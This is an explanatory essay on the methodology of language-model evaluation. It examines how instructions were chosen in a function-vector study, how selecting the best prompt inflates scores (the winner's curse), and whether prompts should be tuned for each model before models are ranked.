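The proposer was Llama-3.1-405B, about 50 to 400 times the size of the models under study. Its prompt starts "You are powerful model helping write prompts to help smaller models". The model is given input–output pairs from an undescribed task and has to deduce the task, write down its reasoning and then write ten prompts that "might help a smaller model perform this task".

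Davidson and colleagues used two versions of this prompt. One limits instructions to ten words. The other allows whatever length the smaller model needs but forbids examples of the task. The ban addresses a problem in Automatic Prompt Engineer, where some of the instructions GPT-3 wrote were little more than strings of solved examples. For each task, the researchers ran each version 20 times and removed exact duplicates, leaving up to 200 short and 200 long candidates. This took about 2,000 calls to the large model across all tasks. Most of the short instructions were 16 tokens or fewer, and most of the long ones were 64 or fewer.

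Many of the sample instructions in the appendix are what a person might write, such as "Map country names to their capitals" for capitals and "Generate a word that cancels out the meaning of the input word" for antonyms. "Identify the administrative center" is vaguer because it doesn't mention countries.

Other samples seem to fit the pairs the proposer saw better than they fit the task. For matching products to companies, it wrote "Which company created this software?" and "Identify the company that created this file format", although the data set covers commercial products in general. In another task, the model must pick one word out of five, and the data set's name suggests that the right word is a concept among objects. The proposer's attempts, which can't all be right, included "Select the word that is not a noun", "Identify the adverb or adjective in the list" and "Determine the word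 in the list that is a verb or an action". These are all samples from the pool, and the selection step may have removed them.

### Which examples choose the winners

Davidson and colleagues split each data set into 70% for training and 30% for testing. For each model and task, they kept the five instructions with "the highest accuracy over the training split". They took 20 successful prompts with each instruction and made five uninformative prompts to match it, giving the 100 successful and 25 uninformative prompts needed for the averages. They did this separately for the short and long instructions and averaged the final results.

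The function vectors were then evaluated on the test split, so their accuracy was measured on questions that had not been used to choose the instructions they were derived from.

The paper also reports each model's accuracy when given its best instruction without any vector, but does not state which split those accuracies use. If they come from the training split, they are somewhat inflated.

It is also unclear whether the pairs shown to the proposer can reappear as test questions, because the paper does not specify which part of the data they come from. Davidson and colleagues' guide to the released code gives a command for generating instructions that takes only the length (short or long) and the names of the data sets, so it has no setting for a split or a random seed. That would fit a draw from the whole data set, but the script could also contain a fixed split.

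The possible overlap depends heavily on the size of the data set. The paper doesn't say how many pairs each call showed the proposer, but if it was ten, drawn at random from the whole set, then over 20 calls the proposer would see about 65% of the 197 country–capital pairs at least once, but only about 8% of the 2,398 antonym pairs. Even the larger overlap would probably do little harm, because a ten-word instruction can't contain many answers and the long instructions may not contain examples. Each instruction also comes from a single call, which would show the proposer only about 5% of the capital pairs.

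### A different five for every model

The code generates the candidate instructions once for each data set and then filters them for each model, so all twelve models start from the same pool. After filtering, two models may have entirely different sets of five instructions, and the paper does not report how many they share.

Davidson and colleagues kept the five best instructions by analogy with the original method, which uses only prompts that work. Their intuition was that the most effective instructions would give the clearest representation of the task. This makes sense for finding a representation inside one model, but when two models are compared, a difference could come from the models or from the instructions they received.

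The accuracies without a vector give some idea of how much selection matters. The table shows the percentage accuracy of eight of the twelve models, averaged over the tasks. OLMo-2 is an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Model | Ten demonstrations | Best instruction | Mean of five best | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 65.6 | 62.8 | 54.8 | 17.8 |
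| Llama-3.2-1B, post-trained | 69.3 | 71.6 | 66.0 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 75.3 | 76.5 | 71.1 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, post-trained | 79.0 | 86.4 | 83.3 | 10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 82.1 | 82.0 | 76.7 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, post-trained | 84.6 | 88.7 | 85.1 | 7.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base | 72.9 | 85.7 | 82.4 | 16.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B, post-trained | 77.4 | 87.0 | 83.6 | 14.7 |

Even with a pool of up to 200 instructions, the five best average 5 to 8 points below the single best for the three base Llama models in the table, and 3 to 6 points below it for their post-trained versions. So the base models have fewer good instructions to choose from, or their scores vary more by chance.

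Selecting instructions more narrowly for each model also shrinks the gap between sizes. The post-trained 1B and 8B models are 17 points apart with each model's best instruction and 19 points apart with the average of its best five. For the base versions, the gaps are 19 and 22 points. Averaging over the whole pool of instructions would probably show a wider gap still, though that extrapolates from only two levels of selection.

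These results also bear on why Automatic Prompt Engineer did badly on InstructEval's base models. With its best instruction, the base Llama-3.1-8B scored as well as it did with ten demonstrations, and the base OLMo-2 scored almost 13 points higher than it did with demonstrations. Base models can evidently make good use of instructions that another model wrote, at least when those instructions are selected on the model that will use them. The older Llama-2-7B did worse with its best instruction (65.9%) than with demonstrations (74.0%). InstructEval's models were older still, which may explain some of the difference, and most of its tasks were harder.

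The table compares the best instruction from a large pool with a random draw of demonstrations. The "best instruction" column is higher for every post-trained model, but this doesn't show that instructions work better than demonstrations. Davidson and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, and they call the accuracies a "skyline", a ceiling against which to compare their vectors.

### Tasks that a model fails

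A function vector needs 100 successful prompts, 20 for each of the five instructions. Davidson and colleagues excluded a task for any model that had too few. Like Todd and colleagues, they also chose the top heads using only the tasks on which the model beat chance, because a model that can't do a task has no working representation of it. They report that most tasks with too few successful prompts were also ones on which the model hadn't beaten chance.

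This is reasonable for each model on its own, but it can distort an average across models. Suppose there are 40 easy tasks and 10 hard ones, with the following invented accuracies.

| Invented accuracies | Small model | Large model | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 easy tasks | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| 10 hard tasks | 5 | 30 | 25 |
| All 50 tasks | 41 | 54 | 13 |
| Hard tasks left out for the small model only | 50 | 54 | 4 |

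The small model's score rises from 41 to 50 because ten tasks it failed badly are excluded from its score. This shrinks the gap between the models from 13 points to 4, which is smaller than the gap on either the easy or the hard tasks. Excluding the hard tasks for both models would give a gap of 10 points, which is at least a fair comparison on the easy ones.

The same rule requires a different accuracy on each data set, because it counts successes rather than the share of correct answers. A model needs roughly 14% accuracy to reach 20 successes on the country–capital training split, which has about 138 pairs, but just over 1% on the antonym training split, which has about 1,680. A weak model is therefore more likely to have a task dropped if the data set is small.

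The appendices list the 50 tasks but not which ones were excluded for each model. Most models probably had few exclusions, since even the weakest averaged 55% with its five best instructions. The accuracies in the table of real models cover what the paper calls "the full set of tasks", so the exclusions mainly affect the results with function vectors. Publishing the list of tasks for each model, or an average over the tasks that every model passed, would show how much the exclusions matter.

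### Tasks without an answer format

Davidson and colleagues left out six more tasks for all models. Three were classifying AG News articles by topic, answering CommonsenseQA's multiple-choice questions and judging the sentiment of film reviews. The other three were naming a person's instrument, occupation or sport. The instructions from Llama-3.1-405B often didn't specify the answer format.

The study scores a model on the next token it produces, so an instruction has to state the answer format, which ten demonstrations would make obvious. In one CommonsenseQA question about where a business restaurant is likely to be, the correct answer is "d", the letter for "business sector". A model that writes "business" gets no credit, even though it is right about the restaurant.

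The omission removes tasks on which instructions would have compared worst with demonstrations. AG News was also Automatic Prompt Engineer's worst task in InstructEval. But the omission removes the same six tasks for every model, so it doesn't create the mismatch between models that the success rule can.

The researchers acknowledge the gap and suggest combining instructions with demonstrations, or asking the proposer to include the answer format. The problem looks fixable for at least half of these tasks. Yang and colleagues kept the questions about instruments, occupations and sports in their own study and used fixed instruction templates.

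Scoring by the next token probably affects the other tasks too. An instruction that leads to "Cairo" will score higher than one that leads to "The capital of Egypt is Cairo", so the five winning instructions will tend to be those that make a particular model answer immediately. The best instruction for a verbose post-trained model could differ from the best one for a base model.

### Correct answers only

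The average head outputs come only from prompts that the model answered correctly, because including failures would mix the task with whatever else the model was doing when it failed. A function vector therefore reflects how a model represents a task when it succeeds, and a weak model may succeed on only an unusual minority of the prompts.

Todd and colleagues checked a related filter, which limited their main tests of the vectors to questions that the model could answer with ten demonstrations. When they removed the filter for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the vectors' effects stayed almost the same. This suggests that the choice of test questions made little difference in that model, but it doesn't show what would happen if failed prompts were included in the averages.

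Some evidence suggests that failures would look different from successes. Yang and colleagues compared successful and failed prompts for the same tasks and found that the successful ones activated more of the attention heads that encode the task, and did so more strongly. In some failed prompts, heads for a competing task were active instead. Davidson and colleagues studied only successes, so their results can't explain why one instruction works and another doesn't, though they weren't asking that question.

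### Base and post-trained models

Davidson and colleagues found that function vectors from instructions work much better in post-trained models than in base models. If anything, their choices made this difference harder to find, because each base model received the five texts that suited it best, and tasks it failed could be excluded. These choices are therefore unlikely to explain the difference, although its measured size could be wrong.

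OLMo-2 provides the cleanest comparison because its developers released the model after each stage of post-training. With the five best instructions, the base version scored 82.4% and the three later versions scored between 83.2% and 83.9%. All four versions probably lost nearly the same tasks. But the function vectors became more effective after fine-tuning on example responses and again after training on preferences. The last stage, reinforcement learning, added little.

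For Llama-3.1-8B, the choice of layer at which to insert the vectors matters more. Following the original method, the researchers inserted every vector a third of the way through the model. In the base 8B model that is layer 11, but instruction vectors worked best at layer 15, so part of the model's poor performance comes from inserting them too early. Repeating the analysis at each model's best layer gave higher accuracies but the same overall pattern.

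Selecting instructions separately for each model complicates one experiment more seriously. The researchers took an instruction vector from a post-trained model and added it to the base version of the same model. Accuracy rose substantially in three models, while the Llama-3.2 models gained little or lost slightly. They concluded that vectors from post-trained models steer base models better than the base models' own vectors do. But the two vectors came from different instructions as well as different models. Building both from the same five instructions could separate these effects.

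### Models of 1 and 8 billion parameters

Comparisons between model sizes are the most sensitive to how the instructions were chosen. Davidson and colleagues report that instruction vectors raise accuracy less in the 1B Llama models and suggest that the method benefits from more capable models. As with base models, choosing the best five instructions and dropping failed tasks should both favour the weaker model, so the 1B models probably do benefit less, but the size of the difference is unreliable.

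The models also differ in generation and training. The 1B and 3B models are from Llama-3.2 and the 8B model is from Llama-3.1. The paper describes the Llama-3.2 models as distilled, meaning they learned partly from the outputs of larger models. The researchers list model size among their limitations and say they do not explore scaling. They also ran each setting with only one random seed, so a different split could have produced a different five. They thought repeating the experiments would take too much compute, since extracting the instruction vectors alone had already taken about 3,600 runs.

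### Instructions and demonstrations

The main conclusion, that the two kinds of prompt rely on mostly different heads, comes from comparisons within each model, so it isn't affected by the 1B and 8B models receiving different texts. Lost tasks can't explain it either. The post-trained 8B model scored 85% with its five best instructions, so it can have lost few tasks, yet its overlap is just four heads.

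The number of texts is a more plausible concern. The 100 instruction prompts for a task use only five different instructions, while the 100 demonstration prompts can each use a different set of examples, so some heads on the instruction list might reflect those five wordings. Davidson and colleagues partly checked this by repeating the extraction with short and long instructions and with all three kinds of uninformative text, and the top heads changed little. But the short and long instructions came from the same proposer and went through the same selection, so instructions written by people, or a random sample from the pool, would be a stronger test.

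The top 20 heads also had a larger average causal effect for demonstrations, 2.2 to 4.8 times that for instructions in the four models the study focuses on. The selection favoured instructions here, so it can't have produced this result. The evidence that the two vectors carry different information is weaker. Adding both to a model usually helped more than adding one, but in some cases adding the same vector twice helped about as much as adding both.

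Davidson and colleagues limit their conclusion to function vectors, and later work supports that limit. Yang and colleagues looked for attention heads whose output translates directly into words describing the task, such as "cities" when the task is to name a capital. In the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, instructions and demonstrations shared 73% of these heads on average over 17 tasks. The heads could restore between about 10% and 90% of task performance, depending on the task. Yang and colleagues still treat function vectors as a separate representation that depends more on the style of prompt.

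*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports a similar division in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. Function vectors for different concepts pointed in nearly the same direction when the prompts had the same format, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 out of a maximum of 1. Vectors built from a different set of attention heads grouped by concept across formats. The low overlap that Davidson and colleagues found therefore seems to be a real property of function vectors, not a by-product of giving each model its own five instructions. It doesn't rule out a common representation of the task elsewhere in a model.

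## How much choosing the best instruction inflates a score

Davidson and colleagues kept the five instructions with the highest training accuracy out of as many as 200, so the winner's curse probably inflated their training scores. Simple arithmetic shows how large this error can get. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured it for instructions written by language models.

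### The best of 200 equal instructions

Suppose a model would answer 60% of all questions of some kind correctly under a certain instruction. On a set of 25 such questions, it would get 15 right on average, but it could easily get 13 or 18, depending on which questions are in the set. The standard error of its score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 25), or 9.8 percentage points. With only one instruction, the score is about as likely to be too low as too high.

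That stops being true when a researcher picks the highest of several scores. The EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* page quotes a simple example from the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler. Three options are all worth zero, and the estimate of each option's value has a standard error of one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average.

The error grows with the number of options. Let κ_K be the average of the highest of K independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula that works for 2 to 100 million draws:

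κ_K ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln K) + 0.942)⁴

For 3 draws this gives 0.85, as in Smith and Winkler's example, and for 200 it gives 2.74.

Now suppose that 200 candidate instructions all have a true accuracy of 60% and that their errors are independent, as if each candidate had its own 25 questions. The highest score should be about 2.74 × 9.8 = 27 points too high. This estimate uses a normal approximation, and an exact calculation gives 25 points. With the top-scoring instruction, the model would typically answer 21 of the 25 questions correctly, so the researcher would report an accuracy of 84% for an instruction that is no better than the other 199.

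With 200 candidate instructions, each scored on 100 questions, the standard error of each score is 4.9 points and the winner's score is about 13 points too high. The number of questions affects this inflation more than the number of candidates does. Using four times as many questions halves it, while using ten times as many candidates raises it only from 13 to 17 points.

The same calculation applies to Davidson and colleagues' data sets. If 200 instructions all had a true accuracy of 60%, the highest score would be about 11 points too high on the 138 or so country–capital pairs in the training split, and about 3 points too high on the 1,680 antonym pairs. These figures are close to a worst case, because real instructions are neither independent nor equally good.

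### Why real candidates show less

In practice, all 200 candidate instructions are tested on the same questions. An easy selection set raises all their scores together without favoring any one candidate, and the effects of easy and hard sets cancel out in the long run. Luck can separate two candidates only on questions where one leads to a right answer and the other to a wrong one.

If one of two equally good candidates is right and the other wrong on a share d of the n questions, the part of the noise that affects which one scores higher has a standard deviation of √(d / 2n) per candidate. Independent candidates with 60% accuracy would differ on 48% of the questions, which gives 9.8 points for 25 questions, as before. Two rewordings of the same instruction will usually differ on far fewer. If they differ on 12%, the standard deviation is 4.9 points for 25 questions, and the best score of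 200 candidates is about 13 points too high. With 100 questions, it is about 7 points too high.

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model's proposals tend to be similar, so 20 proposals may amount to fewer than 20 independent attempts.

Real candidates also differ in quality, so the winner may deserve part of its lead. Hu and Tang use a model that separates merit from luck. A candidate's measured gain over the current instruction is the sum of three things: its true gain, an error that all candidates share because they face the same questions and the same current instruction, and an error of its own. Let s be the standard deviation of the true gains and e that of the candidates' own errors. If both are normally distributed and the selection set is fresh, then on average:

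- the winner's measured lead over the average candidate is κ_K × √(s² + e²)
- the real part of this lead is κ_K × s² / √(s² + e²)
- the part due to luck is κ_K × e² / √(s² + e²)

The real share of the lead is therefore s² / (s² + e²). When all candidates are equally good, s is zero and the whole lead is luck. When s and e are equal, half the lead is real. Animal breeders have long used the same formula to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

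The formula gives the winner's lead over the *average candidate*, so the winner can still be worse than the researcher's original instruction. If the average candidate is 10 points worse than the original, a real lead of 7 points still leaves the winner 3 points worse.

### Choosing with very few examples

A small selection set makes the winning score less accurate and a good instruction harder to find. Perez, Kiela and Cho showed this in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021), a year before Automatic Prompt Engineer appeared. Large models were known for learning a task from a handful of examples, but researchers had often used many more labelled examples to choose the prompt. Perez and his colleagues tested how well the models did without the hidden help of those extra examples.

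They tested nine models, from 82 million to 175 billion parameters, on 41 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born. For each kind they had about 12 prompts and only five labelled examples, which they used to choose a prompt by two standard methods. One method, cross-validation, uses each example in turn as the question and the other four as demonstrations.

The chosen prompts were only slightly better than random ones. On average they scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt and closed 20–40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best. For most model sizes, cross-validation chose a prompt that beat the average only about 56% of the time. For the largest model, GPT-3, it chose the best prompt in 21% of cases, against 9% for a random guess. The best prompt was chosen for its held-out accuracy, so some of its lead may have been luck too.

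Prompt selection can also distort comparisons between models. Perez and colleagues found that a model whose prompt had been chosen using many held-out examples often beat a larger model whose prompt had been chosen using five. A table that mixed the two would make the smaller model look more capable, when the real difference was how many labelled examples the researchers had used to choose each prompt.

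### Inflation in Hu and Tang's experiments

Hu and Tang had Qwen models improve their own instructions. Each run starts from one sentence, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, the model receives the current instruction, a description of the task and four questions it got wrong, and writes four new versions. The program scores them on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items, and the best one replaces the current instruction if it scores higher. The selection set stays the same for all 20 rounds.

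Scores on another 600 items, which the program never uses to write or select instructions, measure how good the instructions really are. The tasks are sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

After some exploratory runs, Hu and Tang wrote down five hypotheses, then ran the main study with new held-out items and eight runs per setting. The table shows the results when the program kept every version that scored higher. Inflation is the selection score minus held-out accuracy, and real gain is the improvement in held-out accuracy since the first sentence, both in points.

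| Model and task | Inflation, 16 items | 64 items | 256 items | Real gain, 16 items | 64 items | 256 items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |

With 16 selection items, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high, and with 256 it was 1 to 5 points too high. This drop in inflation was statistically significant in three of the four settings and just missed significance on Banking77 (p = 0.058). Banking77 is still the most worrying case because, with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points over the run while the real accuracy fell slightly.

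The real gains fit the hypotheses less well. Hu and Tang expected larger selection sets to lead to better instructions. This happened on TREC but not on GSM8K. On TREC, using 256 items instead of 16 added 10.5 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger one. They had also expected small selection sets to lower accuracy substantially on Banking77, because it had fallen by 5.4 points in three exploratory runs. In the eight new runs it fell by only 0.6 points, which is within the noise.

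In separate runs, Hu and Tang scored every new version on 600 held-out items, including the versions the program rejected. On TREC, 75–100% of the first-round versions were better than the original sentence. After the first round, only 4–39% of the rewrites improved on the instruction they were meant to replace, depending on the model and task. The average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points.

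Inflation gets worse when most candidates are harmful, because a harmful candidate is chosen only when noise makes it look better than the current instruction. Suppose a candidate is 5 points worse and the noise in the comparison is also 5 points. It will look better about 16% of the time, and in those cases its measured gain will average 2.6 points, which is 7.6 points too high.

Hu and Tang also checked their formula against these runs. With 16 selection items, only 1–51% of the winner's measured lead was real, depending on the setting. Over selection sets of 8 to 256 items, the formula predicted this share with an average error of about 6 percentage points. In the main study's runs, they could compare it only with changes made in the first round, before the program had reused the selection set. With 16 items, the measured gains from those changes were 9.1 points too high on average, and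 the formula predicted 9.0. But it was off by several points in single settings. On Banking77, for example, it predicted 7.0 when the actual figure was 12.9. The formula is therefore useful for estimating how inflation depends on the size of the selection set, but not accurate enough to correct an individual score.

In most of these runs, the same small model wrote the instructions and followed them. Hu and Tang also had a 14-billion-parameter model write instructions for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. On TREC, with 256 selection items, this raised the real gain from 24.2 to 32.8 points. But with 16 items, the selection scores were still inflated by 14 to 22 points on the three tasks, no less than when the small model wrote its own instructions.

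### Inflation in other optimizers

Hu and Tang found the same problem in GEPA and MIPROv2, two widely used prompt optimizers. GEPA uses a model to revise prompts based on descriptions of their failures, while MIPROv2 searches among a fixed set of proposed instructions. The target model had 4 billion parameters, and the model proposing prompts had 27 billion. The table compares the gain in the optimizer's own validation score with the gain on 600 held-out items, in points.

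| Optimizer and task | Reported gain, 16 items | Real gain | Reported gain, 256 items | Real gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

These figures show the wrong conclusion a researcher would draw from the score that the optimizer uses. They don't cast doubt on the gains in the original GEPA paper, which were measured on separate test sets.

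GEPA's real gains were about the same with 16 validation items as with 256. One likely reason is that the comparison fixed the number of model calls, so with fewer validation items GEPA could use more of those calls on new prompts. With the same number of calls, it revised its prompts about ten times as often with 16 items as with 256. MIPROv2, however, chose from practically the same instructions in both cases, and on TREC the larger set doubled its real gain. So a small selection set always makes the score less reliable, but it doesn't always lead to a worse instruction.

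Giummarra and colleagues propose a test of whether a gain is large enough to take seriously. They calculate the difference between the new prompt's score and the original's on each validation item. They then subtract the average difference from each of these and flip the signs at random to simulate a candidate with no real advantage. They simulate as many candidates as the optimizer tried, keep the best, and repeat this 20,000 times.

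Two of their results on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 show why this is useful. The optimizer SkillOpt, which edits a document of advice for the model, gained 6.0 points after 20 attempts on 50 items. By chance alone, the best of 20 would typically gain 6.2 points, and on the test set the gain shrank to 0.4. GEPA also gained 6.0 points, on a slightly different score, but with only 3 candidates and 100 items. The typical gain by chance would be 1.9 points, and 4.4 points of GEPA's gain remained on the test set.

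The check isn't a reliable rule, and Giummarra and colleagues don't present it as one. With another target model, SkillOpt again gained 6 points on its selection set, and this time the test score rose by 3.6 points. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several texts, the same optimizer raised the selection score from 0.620 to 0.776, but the test score fell by 3.2 points.

Other experiments from 2026 also found inflated scores, though by different amounts. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 optimized prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the validation items and 5.2 on the test items, so about two thirds of the gain carried over. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) reports that a prompt chosen on 24 tasks produced a clear gain on 500 held-out tasks, but a smaller gain than on the original 24.

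Very small sets can also hide real differences. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development items right, but their accuracies were 8.3 points apart on 120 held-out items. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of clinical notes, found that improvements of 5 to 7 points on 20 consultations disappeared on 47 others, though even 47 are too few to rule out a small real improvement.

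### Stricter rules for keeping an instruction

If luck lets bad instructions through, it seems natural to demand stronger evidence before accepting an instruction. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares the usual rule, "keep it if the score went up", to testing many hypotheses on the same data and publishing whichever results are significant. Its experiments with small Qwen models applied this rule to scores on 40 questions and used another 120 to check whether each change had really helped.

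In one experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful sentence in the instruction so that removing it would be a large and certain improvement. The usual rule made about three changes per run, and 30–42% of them brought no improvement on the 120 questions. When there was no real improvement to find and the models' answers varied randomly, the same rule made 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72–100% of them were useless.

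PACE replaces the rule with a betting game. It compares the old and new instructions on the same questions and ignores those the model answers correctly with both or with neither. The game starts with a stake of 1 and bets half the current stake on the new instruction for each remaining question. The stake therefore grows by half when the model is right only with the new instruction and shrinks by half when it is right only with the old one. PACE accepts the new instruction if the stake reaches 20. If the new instruction is no better, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, even though the test can stop at any time.

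In the experiment with the planted sentence, PACE accepted only the one real improvement. But its guarantee applies to each decision separately, not to a whole run, so we could expect up to five false acceptances after 100 useless candidates. The test also requires at least eight more wins than losses, which is rare with a selection set of 16 items. Hu and Tang point out that the guarantee no longer holds if the researcher first picks the best of several candidates or reuses the same questions across rounds.

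Hu and Tang tried stricter rules, with disappointing results. One rule used earlier runs to estimate how often new instructions help, and another chose the winner on half of the selection set and confirmed it on the other half. With 16 items, the final instructions were 2.1 and 1.6 points worse, respectively, than under the usual rule, although both differences could be due to chance. A standard significance test was much too strict on TREC, where using it lost 7.4 points of real gain for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger one.

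This part of the study did not include PACE. In an exploratory test of single decisions, each with 16 fresh items, PACE avoided the small average loss that the usual rule caused, mostly because it accepted so little.

Stricter rules don't help over a whole run, possibly because reusing the selection set already makes the usual rule stricter. An instruction that won by luck keeps its inflated score, and every later candidate has to beat that score. Hu and Tang found patterns that fit this explanation but did not test it directly. When they drew a new selection set for every round in one exploratory setting, the final gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3.

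### How to report the result

Correcting the reported score is easier than preventing the inflation. Hu and Tang recommend scoring the first and final instructions on items not used in the selection. With 64 such items, this takes 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of the number that a run with 16 selection items already needs. Over 151 runs with 16 selection items, the gain measured on the selection items was 10.8 points too high on average, while the gain measured on the 64 unused items was correct on average.

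A single estimate from 64 untouched items is still imprecise. Its typical error was 5.7 points, much smaller than the 15.5 points for the gain on the selection set, but nearly as large as the average real gain in those runs, which was 6.2 points. Measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred untouched items. If the selection set is already large, 64 untouched items may even give a less accurate estimate than the selection set does. With 256 selection items, the typical error was 4.7 points for the gain on the selection set and 6.7 points for the estimate from 64 untouched items.

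When labelled examples are scarce, setting some aside for a final check leaves fewer for choosing a prompt. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise called SIREN. The search runs on one set of examples and ends with a fixed shortlist of prompts. SIREN then repeatedly splits a separate set in two, using one half to set each prompt's weight and the other to measure how well the weighted choice performs. The final estimate is the average over all the splits, with a confidence interval that accounts for the selection.

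This estimate measures how well the procedure of choosing from this shortlist should do on new questions, whereas an ordinary test score measures how good one particular prompt is.

Zhang and colleagues tried SIREN on mathematics and law questions with eleven open models and two search methods. On average, the winning prompt's score on the separate set was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value. As they acknowledge, not all of this difference is inflation. Their reference value uses a soft choice that gives a prompt scoring 40% only about 1.1 times the weight of one scoring 30%. This puts it close to the average score of the shortlist, so part of the difference is the real advantage of using the best prompt.

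Another method in their comparison allows a better estimate of the inflation. They picked the winning prompt on half of the items, scored it on the other half and averaged over ten splits, so no score came from items that helped to choose the prompt. The winner's score on the full set was 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this average in all four combinations of subject and search method. That is far less than Hu and Tang's 13 to 20 points, partly because the search had used other examples, so only the final choice from the shortlist could inflate the score.

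### What a clean test set does not cure

Using a test set that played no part in choosing the instruction removes the inflation. A comparison between two models still depends on how the instruction was chosen, because choosing one improves some models' actual performance more than others'.

Hu and Tang's formula shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a researcher has 16 candidate instructions and selects the best one separately for each of two models. The noise is 5 points for both. True accuracy varies between instructions with a standard deviation of 8 points for the first model, which is sensitive to wording, and 2 points for the second. The average of the best of 16 draws, κ₁₆, is 1.77.

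| Invented example, in points | Sensitive model | Steady model | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winner's lead on the selection set | 16.7 | 9.5 | 7.2 |
| Part due to luck | 4.7 | 8.2 | −3.5 |
| Real lead, as a clean test set would show it | 12.0 | 1.3 | 10.7 |

On the clean test set, the sensitive model scores about 12 points higher with its chosen instruction than with its average one, while the steady model gains only 1.3 points. Choosing the best instruction therefore changes the gap between the models by more than 10 points, without any leakage. The change is larger than on the selection set because more of the lead of the steady model's chosen instruction was due to luck, which doesn't carry over to the test set.

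If a small model averages 50%, a large one averages 65%, and the small model is the sensitive one, choosing the best instruction shrinks the gap from 15 points to about 4. If the large model is the sensitive one, the gap grows to about 26.

A larger selection set would have little effect on this. With no noise, the real gains would be 14.1 and 3.5 points, and the gap would still move by 10.6. The number of candidate instructions matters more, since the gap moves by about 6 points with 4 candidates and almost 17 with 200. A researcher who reports the gap after tuning should therefore say how many instructions each model had to choose from.

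The spreads of 8 and 2 points are invented, but Hu and Tang's data contain one pair even further apart. On Banking77, the true effects of rewritten instructions had a standard deviation of 8.2 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.6 for the 7-billion-parameter one. This comparison is fragile. Each model had written its own instructions. When the 14-billion-parameter model wrote for the smallest one, the spread was only 2.5 points, and when the smallest model wrote for itself but ran on different software, it was 2.7. With 2.5 and 0.6 in the formula, and the same noise and number of candidates as before, the gap would move by only about 2 points. On TREC, the spread was 7.1 points for both sizes, so smaller models aren't always more sensitive.

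The choice of instruction can still change the gap between the two models a lot on TREC. With the instruction "Classify the question.", the smaller model got 10.5% of the 600 held-out questions right and the larger one 37.2%, a gap of 27 points. An instruction that Hu and Tang wrote by hand, which defines all 50 question types, raised the larger model to 54.5% but the smaller one only to 11.3%, widening the gap to 43 points. When each model wrote its own instructions and selected them on 256 items, the smaller model reached about 35% and the larger one about 58%, a gap of 23 points.

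## Tuning instructions for each model before ranking them

When the gap between two models depends this much on their instructions, anyone who publishes a ranking needs a rule for choosing the instructions. Most public leaderboards give every model the same prompt. Two research groups have recently argued that this can produce misleading rankings, and one recommends tuning the prompt for each model first.

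### What each side wants to measure

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimization before Evaluation* that a company choosing a language model should tune the prompt for each candidate before ranking them. Companies that build a product on a model commonly tune its prompt, so they care how the model performs with the tuned prompt. Models also differ in the formats that suit them. Claude models, for instance, do well with XML tags, which mark off the parts of a prompt. A company that ranks models with a prompt it will later replace could therefore choose the wrong one.

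In a tuned evaluation, each model gets its own prompt, which an optimizer produces by starting from the shared prompt and testing changes on that model. Sadjoli and colleagues argue that the tuned score is closer to the best a model can do on the task. They accept static prompts for "model-centric" evaluation, which assumes that a model should work with any prompt, but not for choosing a model for an application.

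HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a collection of benchmarks and leaderboards from Stanford, takes the opposite approach and deliberately uses simple, generic prompts. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) quotes its creators' reason, which was to steer development "towards generic language interfaces" that don't need "model-specific incantations". Most chatbot users don't tune their prompts, so a model that needs special wording to do well has a real weakness for them, and tuning hides it.

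The disagreement is about models that fail under a plain instruction and succeed under a tuned one. The failure is an artifact of the test for a company that will tune its prompt anyway, but it is the result that matters to someone who types a request once and reads the reply. Both scores are legitimate, but the score under a plain instruction is poor evidence of the limits of a model's ability, and tuning makes a score a poor guide to what a casual user will get.

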